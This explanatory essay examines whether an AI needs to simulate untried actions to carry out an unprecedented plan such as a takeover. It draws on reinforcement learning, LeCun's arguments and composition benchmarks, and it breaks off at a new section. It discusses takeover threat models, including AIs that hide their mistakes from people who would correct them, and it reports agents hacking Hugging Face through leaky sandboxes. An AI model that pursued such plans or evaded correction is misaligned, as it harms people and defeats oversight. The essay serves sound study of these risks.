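# Whether an AI Needs to Simulate the Unseen to Carry Out an Unprecedented Plan

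## Habits, foresight and plans without precedent

Some people fear that an advanced AI system could seize power from humans or carry out an attack larger than any in history. Neither has happened, so training data contain no record of how such an attempt would go. Could an AI succeed without first working out the results of actions nobody has tried?

The debate over that question borrows its terms from the psychology of animal learning and from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. Both fields study agents, which are things that observe their surroundings and act on them. An agent's *policy* is its rule, learned or designed, for choosing an action in each situation. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes a policy as π(a | h, g), the probability that the agent takes action a given h, the history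 of what it has observed and done, and g, its task. A chess program has a policy, and a thermostat has a very simple one. The definition doesn't specify what happens between the situation and the action, which is the subject of the dispute.

A *habit* is a response that a situation triggers because the response was rewarded there before, regardless of what its result is worth now. *Model-based decision making and model-free learning* (Drummond and Niv, 2024) gives the example of someone who has moved house but, while chatting with a friend, turns towards the old address. The paper also warns against thinking of habits as stupid, since they can be very sensitive to the surroundings and form through repeated reward.

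A *world model* is anything that lets an agent predict the next state of its surroundings from the present state and an action. People also use the term more loosely, for video generators among other things, but the debate needs only this narrow sense. *Counterfactual simulation* means using a world model to work out what would happen if the agent took an action, before taking it and without having seen it taken in that situation. An agent may have a world model and fail to consult it. An *unprecedented plan* here means a plan that nobody has ever carried out as a whole, though people may have carried out every part of it.

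### Two ways of choosing

*Model-free* choice runs on stored values. Write s for the state the agent is in now and a for an action open to it. Q(s, a) is a single number, the total reward the agent expects if it takes a in s, counting later rewards as well as the immediate one. The rule is:

> Take the action a with the highest Q(s, a).

The agent learns these numbers by trial and error. After each action it compares what it got with what it expected, and moves the stored number part of the way towards the result. The number is a forecast only of how good things will be, not of what will happen.

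*Model-based* choice needs two other quantities. T(s′ | s, a) is the world model: the probability that state s′ comes next if the agent takes action a in state s. V(s′) is the worth of reaching s′, including whatever reward comes on arrival and later. The rule is:

The agent takes the action a with the highest Σ T(s′ | s, a) × V(s′), where Σ is the sum over every possible next state s′.

In words, the agent multiplies the value of each possible result of the action by its probability and adds the products. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) keeps the reward on arrival and the later rewards as separate terms, which makes no difference here. To plan several steps, the agent repeats the calculation from each imagined state, and the possibilities branch into a tree.

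Suppose a rat, or a program, faces two levers. The left one delivers food eight times in ten and the right one delivers water five times in ten. Food and water are each worth 10, and getting nothing is worth 0. After long practice the stored values are 8 for the left lever and 5 for the right, and an agent of either kind pulls left. Now the food becomes worthless, say because the rat has eaten its fill. The habit still picks the left lever, since the stored numbers are still 8 and 5. The model-based chooser recomputes. The left lever now comes to 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0 = 0, the right one to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, and the agent switches before it has pulled anything. (Psychologists run this comparison on real animals, under the name of outcome devaluation.)

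The agent does eventually correct the habit, but only by pulling the lever. If each unrewarded pull moves the stored value a quarter of the way to zero, 8 falls to 6 and then to 4.5, and the agent goes right on its third try. Wasting two pulls matters little in a lever box but would be serious in an undertaking where the first failure ends the attempt.

The agent can't simply patch the 8 because, as Drummond and Niv explain, a stored value does not show how it was calculated. The 8 might have come from an 80% chance of something worth 10 or from the certainty of something worth 8. They give the example of a blocked road. An agent with a map can plan a new route as soon as it learns of the block, while an agent with only stored values has to run into the block before its values change.

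The takeover debate concerns actions without precedent, like pulling a lever that nobody has ever pulled. A table of stored values holds only the designer's initial number for that lever, and a world model that merely tallies past pulls has no data on it either. To foresee what an untried lever does, an agent needs a model that generalises from the lever's appearance, its wiring or something the agent has read about levers. Neural networks generalise both when they model the world and when they estimate the value of actions directly. A network that computes Q will therefore return a value for an unfamiliar lever, and that value may even be accurate. So an agent's ability to handle new actions doesn't depend only on whether it is model-free or model-based. It also depends heavily on how accurate the network's guesses are outside its experience.

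Foresight also takes a lot of computation. If an agent evaluates its prospects by averaging many imagined futures, the number it needs grows exponentially with their length, as Carvalho and colleagues point out, and errors in the model accumulate with every imagined step. Drummond and Niv mention that expert chess players rarely calculate many moves ahead in the middle of a game. Instead, they rely on their knowledge of which positions tend to be good, and save the full calculation for the end of the game.

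*Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) treats model-based and model-free choice as the ends of a spectrum. It describes a laboratory task with two successive choices in which a mixture of both methods fitted people's behaviour best, though individuals differed widely. People relied more on the model-free method when they had to do a second demanding task at the same time.

Some designs fall between habit and foresight. An agent can store, for each state, how much future time it expects to spend in every other state, and multiply those expectations by the states' current rewards. Carvalho and colleagues call this the successor representation. Such an agent adapts immediately when rewards change, but not when the layout of the world changes. It would pass the lever test without simulating anything step by step, so a quick change of behaviour does not prove foresight.

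### How a language model becomes an agent

The AI systems at issue are mostly language models. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers first run an enormous amount of text through the network and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. They usually then fine-tune the network on examples of good responses. After that, they train it with reinforcement learning on tasks such as repairing a program. The model makes many attempts at each task, an automatic check scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the successful sequences of tokens more likely.

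To turn the model into an agent, developers put it in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a command line. The model writes a command, and ordinary software executes it and adds the output to the text. The model then reads the longer text and writes its next command. This repeats until the job is finished or abandoned. In the notation above, the growing text is the history h, the assignment is the task g, and the model computes the policy π.

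There is a respectable case that training produces agents that act from habit. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever worked, whether or not the model foresaw why it would work, much as the psychologist Edward Thorndike thought rewards "stamp in" an animal's responses. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of world models for language-model agents, describes many such agents as largely reactive. A web agent may choose a link without modelling how the pages will change over several clicks, and a coding agent may patch a file without simulating what the patch does to the running program. Fine-tuning on examples has a similar weakness, since it often reduces models to memorising whole sequences of steps, according to *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026).

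On the other side, Zhu argues that one network with one training objective can learn both a policy and a world model. In a written record of somebody at work, observations and actions alternate. A network that learns to predict the actions is learning a policy. When it learns to predict the observations that follow, it is also learning what those actions lead to, which is a world model. But Zhu cautions that standard pretraining on language "does not guarantee reliable predictions under unfamiliar interventions", or over long stretches of interaction, and a skeptic could make the same point. The network can predict a plausible result of an action that differs from the actual result.

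The training method doesn't settle the matter either. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and a careless push can make the level unsolvable. The network learned by a model-free method over 250 million steps of play, without being given a world model. The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the network's internal activity to predict whether the agent would later push a box off a given square and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. The predicted directions joined up into routes from boxes to targets, and in one case the agent started with a tempting route, found it infeasible and formed a longer one. By altering the internal representations, the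 researchers could steer the agent into forming and executing a different plan.

That is good evidence that a model-free *method* can produce an agent that forms and evaluates plans. But Sokoban is a favourable setting, because its rules never vary, the whole board is visible, and the agent had practised on a vast number of similar levels. How far language-model agents do the same in the open world is a separate question, and the Sokoban result makes it hard to answer from how they were trained.

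### What "require" and "simulate" can mean

Simulation is not logically necessary for carrying out an unprecedented plan, because an agent could choose its actions at random and succeed by luck. The more interesting claim is that an agent without simulation has no good chance of success in practice. If a plan has twenty steps with four options at each, and only one sequence works, random choice succeeds about once in 1.1 trillion attempts (4 to the power of 20), so something has to narrow the options. Foresight would do this, but the sides disagree about whether anything else could.

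Foresight can be more or less necessary in practice, depending on how many attempts the agent gets and how bad a failure would be. A critic therefore can't answer the skeptic just by pointing out that an agent without foresight might succeed by luck. The skeptic still has to show that foresight is necessary and not merely helpful.

"Simulate" is slippery as well, because a simulation could take place in a dedicated component, in written reasoning, or inside the network's weights.

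The dedicated component is the easiest to recognise. MuZero, a game-playing program, searches through possible futures with a learned model of its environment. A language-model agent can use a second model in a similar way. Given a web page and a proposed click, for example, the second model writes out the page that would result, so the agent can compare several clicks before making one. Li and colleagues call this role "explicitly counterfactual", and *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents a recent language model built for it. Li and colleagues cite single-step accuracy of about 99% for such simulators in structured text environments, mostly simple household and science tasks. At that rate, if errors were independent, a fifty-step simulation would be entirely correct only about 60% of the time. The benefit of extra training also depends on how much of the relevant behaviour the training examples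 cover, according to earlier work that *Qwen-AgentWorld* discusses, and training examples cannot directly cover an action nobody has tried.

A model can simulate outcomes by reasoning in writing, which needs no extra component because the same network writes the prediction and reads it back. For example, before acting, a model may write that deleting a certain file would break the program, and then leave the file alone. People can inspect this kind of simulation, although the written reasons may not be what drove the choice.

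Simulation within the weights leaves no such trace, and the Sokoban agent is the clearest example. Fast-WAM, a robotics system Zhu describes, is harder to classify. It learns to predict future video frames together with actions but can skip the frames when it runs, and it performs about as well as systems that generate both. The benefit of predicting frames seems to come during training, and whether the running system still "simulates" anything depends partly on how one defines the word.

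The lack of a dedicated simulator doesn't show that a system has no foresight, because the foresight could be elsewhere in the system. But doing something clever doesn't show that a system simulates implicitly. If it did, every success would count as simulation by definition, and the skeptic's claim that the system has no foresight could not be tested. The claim that the simulation is in the weights needs some evidence beyond the success itself, such as Bush and colleagues got by reading the agent's plans from its internal activity and then changing them.

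## The skeptic's argument that a takeover needs foresight AI lacks

Skeptics who doubt that an AI could seize power often begin with the missing precedent. Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

1. A takeover is a kind of plan that does not appear in the training record.
2. Learned habits work only where the situation resembles that record.
3. Elsewhere, acting well requires predicting the results of untried actions.
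4. Current AI cannot do this reliably.
5. So current AI cannot carry out a takeover.

Few people defend all five steps in this order. Some skeptics argue from data and focus mostly on steps 1 and 2. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues for steps 3 and 4. Others think the world is too complicated for anyone to predict, which would make step 4 true of future AI as well. These versions are not fully consistent with each other, and an objection can refute one without refuting another.

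### A shortage of tested plans

Language models learn from a huge amount of human text. Chess programs have less text to learn from, but they can play millions of games against themselves, and recognizing checkmate requires no understanding of strategy. Skeptics argue that neither kind of training data exists for plans in the open world, where opponents can respond in any way. Even a very strong chess program won't generate a plan to bribe the arbiter, because its training contains only legal moves.

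Developers could try to make the missing data by having an AI carry out plans in reality, which is slow, expensive and sometimes impossible, or by simulating the results. But a simulator that could grade a plan for seizing a country would have to predict how people, companies and armies respond to things nobody has done to them before, which is the ability the training was supposed to produce. This circularity is a real problem, but it may be possible to overcome. MuZero started with neither a model of its game nor skill at playing it and improved both together, though it could play as many games as its training required.

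Some skeptics estimate that an AI that writes text learns from about a quadrillion (10¹⁵) examples, counting each token of training text as one. If an AI that writes plans needed as many, it would need a quadrillion historical cases, more than anyone has documented. Collecting a single new case might require running a company for three months to see what it earns.

The quadrillion looks too high. *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), the slides for a lecture at Brown University, gives 30 trillion tokens as typical, about a thirtieth as many. Even with the smaller figure, the project looks impractical, since all eight billion people on Earth, each running one three-month trial every quarter, would need more than 900 years to produce 30 trillion results.

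The comparison's weak point is that it matches one whole plan with one token. A written account of a single failed business runs to thousands of tokens, and the model learns from each. Developers also start with a network that has already been trained on the 30 trillion tokens. How many tested plans such a network would need to learn planning is an open question, and we can't work it out from the token count. People learn to plan from very few cases, which some skeptics take as a sign that human learning is different in kind. LeCun makes a similar point about teenagers who learn to drive in 20 hours.

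Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, illustrates the case for step 2 with an imagined machine made entirely of reflexes, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". With enough of these, it might tidy a house reliably. But the machine does not work out how to get a tidy house, so "you shouldn't expect it to find new and strange routes" to one, or to keep succeeding in novel circumstances. Grace guessed that the machine learning of 2022 produced something closer to this than to a determined pursuer of goals, but she said she didn't really know, and that people were not worried about the systems of that time.

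Other skeptics reach a similar conclusion by arguing from ordinary bugs. All complex software has bugs and all people have mental flaws, so an AI will presumably have flaws too. Its developers will fix the ones that interfere with the work they built it for, but the rest will remain, just as Bobby Fischer held conspiracy theories that never hurt his chess. By this reasoning, an AI will be at its worst in tasks nobody designed it for, such as conquering the world.

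That depends on how far conquest differs from the work AI will be doing anyway. *The bullseye framework*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues against AI doom. A commenter objects that taking control of humanity is a lot like running a multinational corporation, which people will want AIs to do. Both involve research, engineering, security and dealing with people. One reply is that a conqueror would have to be close to the best in all of these areas, as hardly any human is. The objection seems right about which flaws developers would fix, but it is less persuasive about the parts of a takeover that have no equivalent in business.

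### LeCun on agents that cannot foresee

*AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reports that LeCun stated step 3 of the argument at Davos in January 2026. He said he could not imagine building agentic systems that cannot predict the consequences of their actions, and that people can plan because they can make such predictions.

In his slides, he argues for step 4 with a contrast much like the one between habit and model-based choice. He says agents built on language models have "no way to imagine the effect of actions". AMI Labs, the company he founded after leaving Meta, is developing agents that plan with a world model.

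LeCun has made stronger and weaker versions of this claim. In a lecture at Brown, he said that "almost none" of today's agents can predict the outcome of their actions (Brown University, 2026, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*). In an interview in *AI for the Real World* with Gamble, whose firm has invested in AMI Labs, he called language models "completely incapable" of it. In Seoul in October, he said only that they don't do it reliably (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*).

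Step 4 needs only the mildest of these, so the skeptic doesn't have to defend "completely incapable," which would be hard to do. Language-model agents can predict results in their written reasoning. LeCun calls such reasoning a very inefficient workaround, but it still counts as foresight. The Sokoban network, which planned without being given a world model, also poses a problem for his view. Whether an agent's foresight is reliable should be settled by measurement.

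LeCun also makes an exception for coding and mathematics, where, he told Gamble, the reasoning consists of manipulating symbols. It's a large exception, since so much of the world now runs on software. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When Forlini (2026) asked him about such incidents in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, LeCun blamed the people in charge, saying that the agents had done what they were asked to do and that the sandboxes meant to contain them were leaky. He may be right about the cause, but his version of step 4 still covers much less of what happens on computers than of what happens in factories and kitchens.

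At Brown, LeCun said that acting without being able to predict the consequences "might be dangerous". He seems to have meant that such agents are unreliable, not that step 5 is wrong. He told Forlini that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He also inferred step 5 from step 4 in a debate with the Google DeepMind researcher Adam Brown, covered by The Decoder, where he argued that language models pose no existential threat at present because they can't truly plan.

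For smarter systems, LeCun relies on goals and guardrails that engineers build in. He has to, because his version of the argument will stop applying once AI gains the ability it lacks in step 4. His own company is trying to create that ability, and he states in his slides that machines will eventually surpass humans.

### Predictions nobody can make

A more durable argument for step 4 is that nobody, however intelligent, could compute some parts of a takeover plan in advance. In quantum physics, for example, the Schrödinger equation governs how electrons behave, but storing its exact solution for many electrons takes far too much memory. On a coarse grid with 10 points in each of three directions, one electron needs 10³ numbers and N electrons need 10³ᴺ. Three water molecules have 30 electrons and would need 10⁹⁰ numbers, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Other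 parts can't be computed because information is missing. For example, no amount of thought would let someone reliably work out a person's password from a chat log on the first guess.

Physicists use approximations and check them against experiments. These skeptics argue that an AI would have to do the same, and that its experiments would take time and might expose it.

*The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, extends the point from molecules to societies. It reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligent AI would kill everyone. The review calls chess a poor guide to such a conflict because both players see the whole board and the rules are simple enough for a program to look many moves ahead. In wars and elections, it argues, planners lack most of the facts. It adds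 that "even the smartest people are still regularly surprised by experimental results", so progress often depends on real-world experience.

The review also points out an apparent inconsistency in Yudkowsky and Soares's position. They say that evolution produces results, like the peacock's tail, whose details nobody could have predicted, however clever. Yet they expect a superintelligence to master the design of living things within about a week. This is a good objection to anyone whose argument requires the AI to be a near-perfect predictor.

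The impossibility of exact prediction supports step 4 less than it appears to, because rough predictions may still be useful. Engineers, for example, build bridges without solving the Schrödinger equation for the steel. The skeptic needs a further premise about how accurate an AI's predictions would have to be for a takeover, and neither the physics nor the peacock example supplies it.

### If nobody can see far ahead

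In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman make a separate argument that people easily mistake for the skeptic's. They accept for the sake of argument that someone may build an AI that makes and carries out plans lasting years, but they question how much such an AI would gain from its intelligence.

*AI will change the world, but won't take it over* argues that in a complex world, sophisticated prediction becomes less valuable as the horizon grows. A sophisticated weather model easily beats a simple one for the next few days, but far enough ahead neither does better than the seasonal average. It argues that the same is true of business and politics, so an AI engineer would be far more useful than an AI chief executive. As evidence it cites scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations. Doctors had scored about 1.2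 standard deviations above average, and chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees only about 0.85, although the executives earned three times as much. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy answers that such tests may stop measuring what matters at that level. This seems a fair criticism, since leading a company may take abilities that an entrance examination misses.

One part of the essay supports the skeptic by giving a reason to doubt that training could teach long plans directly. When a reward comes only at the end of a long series of actions, and any action can lead to a dead end, the chance of learning anything useful falls exponentially with the length of the series. With a 10% risk of a dead end at each step, an agent would get through 50 steps about once in 200 tries. A chess program can return to an earlier position and try another move, but Barak and Edelman note that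 nobody can reset the real world.

Their main claim is different. If simulating years ahead helps an agent very little, then an AI that can't do it is at little disadvantage, and foresight isn't the necessity on new ground that Step 3 takes it to be. The AI would predict the distant future about as poorly as everyone else. A skeptic could reply that a takeover needs accurate long-range prediction and that chaos makes this impossible for anyone. That position is consistent, but the same reasoning would rule out the empires and giant companies that people have founded in the same chaotic world without such predictions.

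Barak and Edelman instead argue from the balance of power. They say a scheming AI would face people who have powerful AI tools of their own, and its skill at long-range strategy wouldn't be enough to beat them. This argument could hold even if every AI had excellent foresight, and it could fail for reasons unrelated to foresight. One commenter on the Alignment Forum imagines AIs that are no better than humans at long-range planning but use superior short-range skills to keep people from detecting and correcting their mistakes. Another argues that the weather is the wrong comparison, because weather varies within limits, while wealth and technology can accumulate for centuries. A side that can't forecast any particular event may still know that more resources will help.

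### Where the steps come apart

Step 1 is true if it refers to the plan as a whole, since no AI has ever taken over. But step 2 is about situations unlike anything in the record, and a plan can be new as a whole while most of the situations in it are familiar. For example, almost every page a language model writes is new as a whole, but its grammar is usually correct.

So the argument is valid only if "unprecedented" means the same thing in both steps. If it means that nobody has carried out the whole plan before, step 1 is true, but step 2 becomes the claim that learned responses fail whenever the whole is new, and those grammatical pages are counterexamples. If it means that the plan's parts, or how they affect one another, are unlike anything in the record, step 2 is plausible, but step 1 requires evidence that a takeover would be unfamiliar in this stronger sense. The absence of completed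 takeovers from the training data doesn't provide that evidence.

The argument has a smaller gap between "cannot do this reliably" in step 4 and "cannot carry out a takeover" in step 5. If each attempt had a 1% chance of working, a hundred independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, since the first failure would put people on their guard, and they might well not allow another. But the skeptic has to argue this, because step 4 alone supports only the claim that any single attempt would probably fail.

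Critics of the argument have four main replies. Some say new plans are built from familiar parts. They grant that nobody has carried out the whole plan, but deny step 1 in the stronger sense the argument needs.

Critics can deny step 3 in two ways. They can argue that an AI can copy foresight from human writing, because people have already worked out and written down what many untried actions would do. They can also argue that an agent can use small trials, instead of foresight, to find out what an action does.

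The remaining reply, which rests partly on a mathematical theorem, is that capable agents already contain a model of the world. Critics who give this reply reject step 4 and directly disagree with LeCun. Those who reject step 3 need not disagree with him, since copied foresight and small trials could be enough even if he were right about every agent now in use.

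## The reply that new plans are built from familiar steps

An engineer who moves a company's records to a new database has never made that exact move, but she has copied tables, written scripts and scheduled downtime many times, and the job consists mostly of those steps. Some critics of the skeptic's argument expect the steps of a takeover, such as writing software, raising money and persuading people, to also be ordinary work that the training record covers in detail. An AI would then need only *compositional generalization*, success on new combinations of skills or parts it learned separately.

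The reply depends on the steps of a takeover being familiar, as the steps of many historical coups may have been. It also depends on the claim that an AI that can do the steps can carry out the whole plan. This second claim doesn't follow from the first, and researchers have tested it in experiments whose results seem to contradict each other.

### More combinations than examples

The best argument that models can combine skills at all is a piece of counting. Suppose a model has learned 1,000 skills. The number of ways to choose five of them is

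> (1000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) ÷ 120 ≈ 8.25 trillion.

At only 50 tokens each, one example of every combination would fill about 400 trillion tokens, more than ten times the 30 trillion that LeCun gives as the size of a typical training set. Real text also repeats the popular combinations and leaves out most of the others. So a model that succeeds on most randomly chosen combinations must be succeeding on many it has never seen.

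In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) combined the known relation between a language model's scale and its errors in predicting text with a simple statistical model of the skills that texts require. They derived that language models should become competent at using several skills together at about the same scale as they become competent at each skill alone.

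Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) turned the idea into a test in *Skill-Mix*. They listed 101 language skills, such as metaphor and red herring, and 100 fairly rare topics. For each question, a few skills and a topic are drawn at random, and the model must write a short text on the topic that shows all the skills. One question required three sentences about dueling that contained a self-serving bias, a metaphor, a statistical syllogism and some everyday physics. The researchers needed more than seven minutes on average to answer questions with four skills. Most models of the time already struggled with three, but GPT-4 did reasonably well with five. Yu and colleagues estimated that at least a third of GPT-4's correct five-skill answers used a mix of skills and topic that was absent from its training data.

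That was good evidence against the view that language models only repeat what they have read, and models have improved a great deal since. But the skills in a paragraph are mostly independent. A metaphor in one sentence doesn't make the syllogism in the next one invalid, and the grader accepts the skills in any order. In a plan, every step changes the conditions for later steps. Counting the possible orders multiplies the 8.25 trillion combinations by 120, to about a quadrillion, which makes memorization even less plausible. Because each step affects the later ones, many of these sequences won't work, however well the agent performs each step.

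### Two correct plans that can't be joined

A puzzle with three blocks shows how this can go wrong. Researchers in automated planning call it the Sussman anomaly, after Gerald Sussman, who described it in the 1970s. Blocks A and B are on the table, and block C is on A. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The agent may move only one block at a time, and that block must have nothing on top of it.

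The goal has two parts, "A on B" and "B on C", and each is easy by itself. For "A on B", the agent moves C to the table and puts A on B. For "B on C", it puts B on C.

If the agent does "A on B" first, it can't put B on C without taking A off again. If it does "B on C" first, it makes a tower with B at the top, C in the middle and A at the bottom. To free A, it then has to take off both B and C, which undoes what it has just achieved. So neither order works, although both plans were correct.

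The solution is to move C to the table, put B on C, and then put A on B. Each of these moves already appears in one of the two small plans. But the agent has to start the plan for "A on B", interrupt it to carry out the whole plan for "B on C", and then finish it, and neither plan contains this ordering.

With toy blocks, an agent that does "A on B" first can undo the mistake by taking A off again, and reach the goal in five moves instead of three. But many real steps are hard to undo, such as announcing a merger or firing someone.

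Plans can also fail even when their steps are compatible, because errors accumulate in action as they do in a long simulation. If an agent performs each step correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes ten steps without error about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰) and fifty steps about 8% of the time.

These figures hold only if the agent never fixes its mistakes. If it noticed and fixed nine out of ten, the failure rate per step would fall from 5% to 0.5%, and it would complete fifty steps 78% of the time. So the success of a long plan depends heavily on whether the agent can catch its mistakes before they do damage.

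### Whether the check is already a simulation

Combining familiar steps therefore requires some way to keep them from interfering with each other. If this always requires simulation, the reply fails as an alternative to foresight because it depends on foresight.

Planning programs have handled such interactions since the 1970s by listing what must be true before each action and what the action changes. Putting A on B requires both to have clear tops, and it leaves B's top covered. Putting B on C requires B's top to be clear. By comparing these lists, a program can determine that B has to go onto C before A goes onto B.

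This counts as counterfactual simulation, since the lists are a small world model and the program uses them to work out the result of a sequence it has never tried. But the program never has to predict the effect of an unfamiliar *action*, because everything on the lists could come from experience with single moves. For a plan made of familiar steps, it may be enough to predict how tried actions combine, which is much less than step 3 of the skeptic's argument requires.

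Building a plan from familiar steps leaves less to simulate only if the lists of each step's effects are complete. They are complete for toy blocks, but not for an office or a ministry. A request for a building's floor plan may be harmless, and so may a question about when the guards change shifts, but someone who receives both may call the police. No list of the effects of single actions would include that response, because it results from the two requests together.

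An agent can also avoid bad interactions without predicting anything. The rule "put all the blocks on the table, then build from the bottom up" solves every puzzle of this kind. An agent that follows it doesn't need to know what would go wrong otherwise, because the interactions were already handled when the rule was designed or learned in training. People use many such rules, like getting a permit before digging. These rules work as long as the new plan involves only the kinds of interactions they were made to handle.

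So the check doesn't have to be a simulation, and when it is, the simulation can be modest. The skeptic's worry is strongest when familiar steps affect each other in an unfamiliar way.

### Training on the parts alone

Researchers can use reinforcement learning to test composition directly, because they can control which tasks a model practices. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained two copies of a small language model on data structures, which are ways of arranging data in a program. One copy practiced single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, while the other practiced sequences in which each operation starts from the result of the last. Both trained for the same number of steps.

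Practice on single operations often made the model better at them but helped little or not at all with sequences, while practice on sequences helped with both. The difference grew when the sequence mixed insertions with deletions, and it was largest for tasks that split into branches whose results the model had to merge later. In those tasks, all the models did the single operations almost perfectly, but the one that had practiced only single operations soon fell to nearly zero as the tasks got larger.

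The researchers also proved a bound that helps to explain this. Let ε be the model's average error on single steps in training. For a task with T steps, in the cases where the bound applies,

> probability of failure ≤ C × ε,

where C measures how well the training examples cover the situations that come up during the whole task. To find C, take each situation, divide the number of times it comes up in an average task by its share of the training examples, and keep the largest ratio. C is at least T. In the best case C equals T, so a ten-step task with a 5% error per step fails at most half the time. But suppose some situation comes up once in every task and makes up only 1% of the training examples. Then C is at least 100, and the bound becomes 100 × 0.05 = 5. Since no probability exceeds 1, this guarantees nothing. The model could be very bad in exactly the situation that every full task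 contains, and its average score on single steps would barely show it.

More precisely, the worry about unfamiliar interactions is that an agent may have to perform a familiar step in a rare state. He and colleagues found a worse problem in branching tasks, where the model sometimes has to choose among several available steps. Single-step practice never includes such a choice, so even a perfect score on individual steps implies nothing about performance on the whole task.

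An earlier benchmark had supported the same conclusion. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on pairs of mathematical skills, with no example that needed both, and then tested it on problems that did. The model improved a lot on the single skills, going from 13% to more than 80% on one kind of geometry problem, but it usually gained about six percentage points or less on the combined problems. For example, training it to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and the roots of polynomials made it no better at finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.

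*OMEGA* is weaker evidence against the reply than it first appears. Sun and colleagues chose problems that can't be solved by applying one skill and then the other. Someone who knows about divisors of numbers and roots of polynomials still has to realize that polynomials have divisors in the same sense, which is arguably a new idea rather than a new combination. The model also did not always master the individual skills in training. On one kind of pattern-matching problem it improved only from 6% to 22%, so it would be unsurprising if it failed on a combination that included such problems. Two pairs of skills did produce larger gains, of 7.5 and 15 points, and the gains shrank when the researchers replaced one skill with a related one.

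### Training on other wholes

The results look much better when the model practices some combinations and is then tested on different ones. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, later presented at ICLR 2026, used made-up functions that transform strings of letters. The model first learned what each function does, then practiced applying one function to the output of another through reinforcement learning. Afterwards it could handle pairs it had never seen together, and chains longer than the two-function ones in its training. The ability also carried over to a different kind of task, provided the model already had the basic skills for that task. Yuan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can teach a model a new skill, that of combining skills it already has.

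Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Composition-RL*, did something similar with real mathematics problems. They linked pairs of problems by replacing a number in the second with a quantity that depended on the answer to the first, so solving the second required solving the first. They trained some models on these double problems and others on the original single ones, then tested both groups on triple problems, which neither had been trained on.

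| Model size (parameters) | Triple problems solved after single-problem training | After double-problem training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.27% | 69.39% |
| 8 billion | 46.42% | 73.73% |
| 14 billion | 70.09% | 80.35% |
| 30 billion | 58.49% | 78.38% |

Two controls suggest that the dependence between the problems matters. When the researchers merely put two problems side by side in one question, the smallest model scored lower on average on standard benchmarks than it did with ordinary training (24.8% against 28.1%). Linked problems raised the score to 30.3%. Telling the model the intermediate value removed the benefit.

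It is less clear that the models learned anything about composing itself. If the three parts of a triple problem are equally hard and independent, a rise in the success rate from 40% to 69% on the whole problem corresponds to a rise from 74% to 88.5% on each part. The models could have achieved all of this improvement by becoming more careful at each part. Someone carrying out a long plan would find that almost as useful as learning to compose.

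In the number puzzle Countdown, the player combines given numbers with the four arithmetic operations to reach a target. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on puzzles with three or four numbers. The models then solved 68–75% of puzzles with five numbers and 41–45% of puzzles with six, counting a puzzle as solved if at least one of 32 attempts succeeded. In another experiment, a model learned to use solutions of the form A/B + C, and longer forms that extend it, even though the researchers had removed every puzzle with such a solution from the training data.

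Some forms were much harder than others. For example, 8/(3 − 8/3) makes 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8. A language model produces this from left to right, so it has to write "8 divided by" before the complicated part that justifies dividing. Park and colleagues call this a "lookahead bottleneck". The smallest model's answers of this form were correct 61% of the time, compared with 77% for the mirror-image form, where the complicated part comes first, and 88% for a balanced form.

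This is some of the best evidence on whether composition needs foresight, and it partly favors the skeptic. Composition went worst where the model had to commit early to something that would help only later. But the gap shrank in the larger models. For division, it was 16 points in the model with 1.5 billion parameters and 3 points in the one with 7 billion, and for subtraction it disappeared. Park and colleagues call the bottleneck a fundamental barrier, which seems too strong given their own numbers.

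### Composition that did not start from nothing

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) reports a result that seems to contradict Yuan and colleagues. The researchers taught a small model arithmetic in a number system with eleven oddly named symbols, so that it couldn't rely on arithmetic it already knew. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on chains of three to five problems, in which each answer feeds into the next problem. The model improved substantially if its earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part chains. Without any chains in that fine-tuning, it did not improve at all, although it could solve the individual problems.

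Another of their experiments helps to explain why. They taught some models to solve problems only by working forwards, others only by working backwards, and others by either method, chosen at random. Forward reasoning suits some of the problems and backward reasoning suits the rest. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, the score of the model taught both methods rose from 47.0% to 95.7%, mostly because it learned when to use each one. The forward-only model's score rose only from 57.0% to 58.3%. It never developed the backward method, even though doing so would have earned it more reward. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning selects among existing ways of reasoning and improves them. They saw no new ones appear.

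### Dividing the task outside the model

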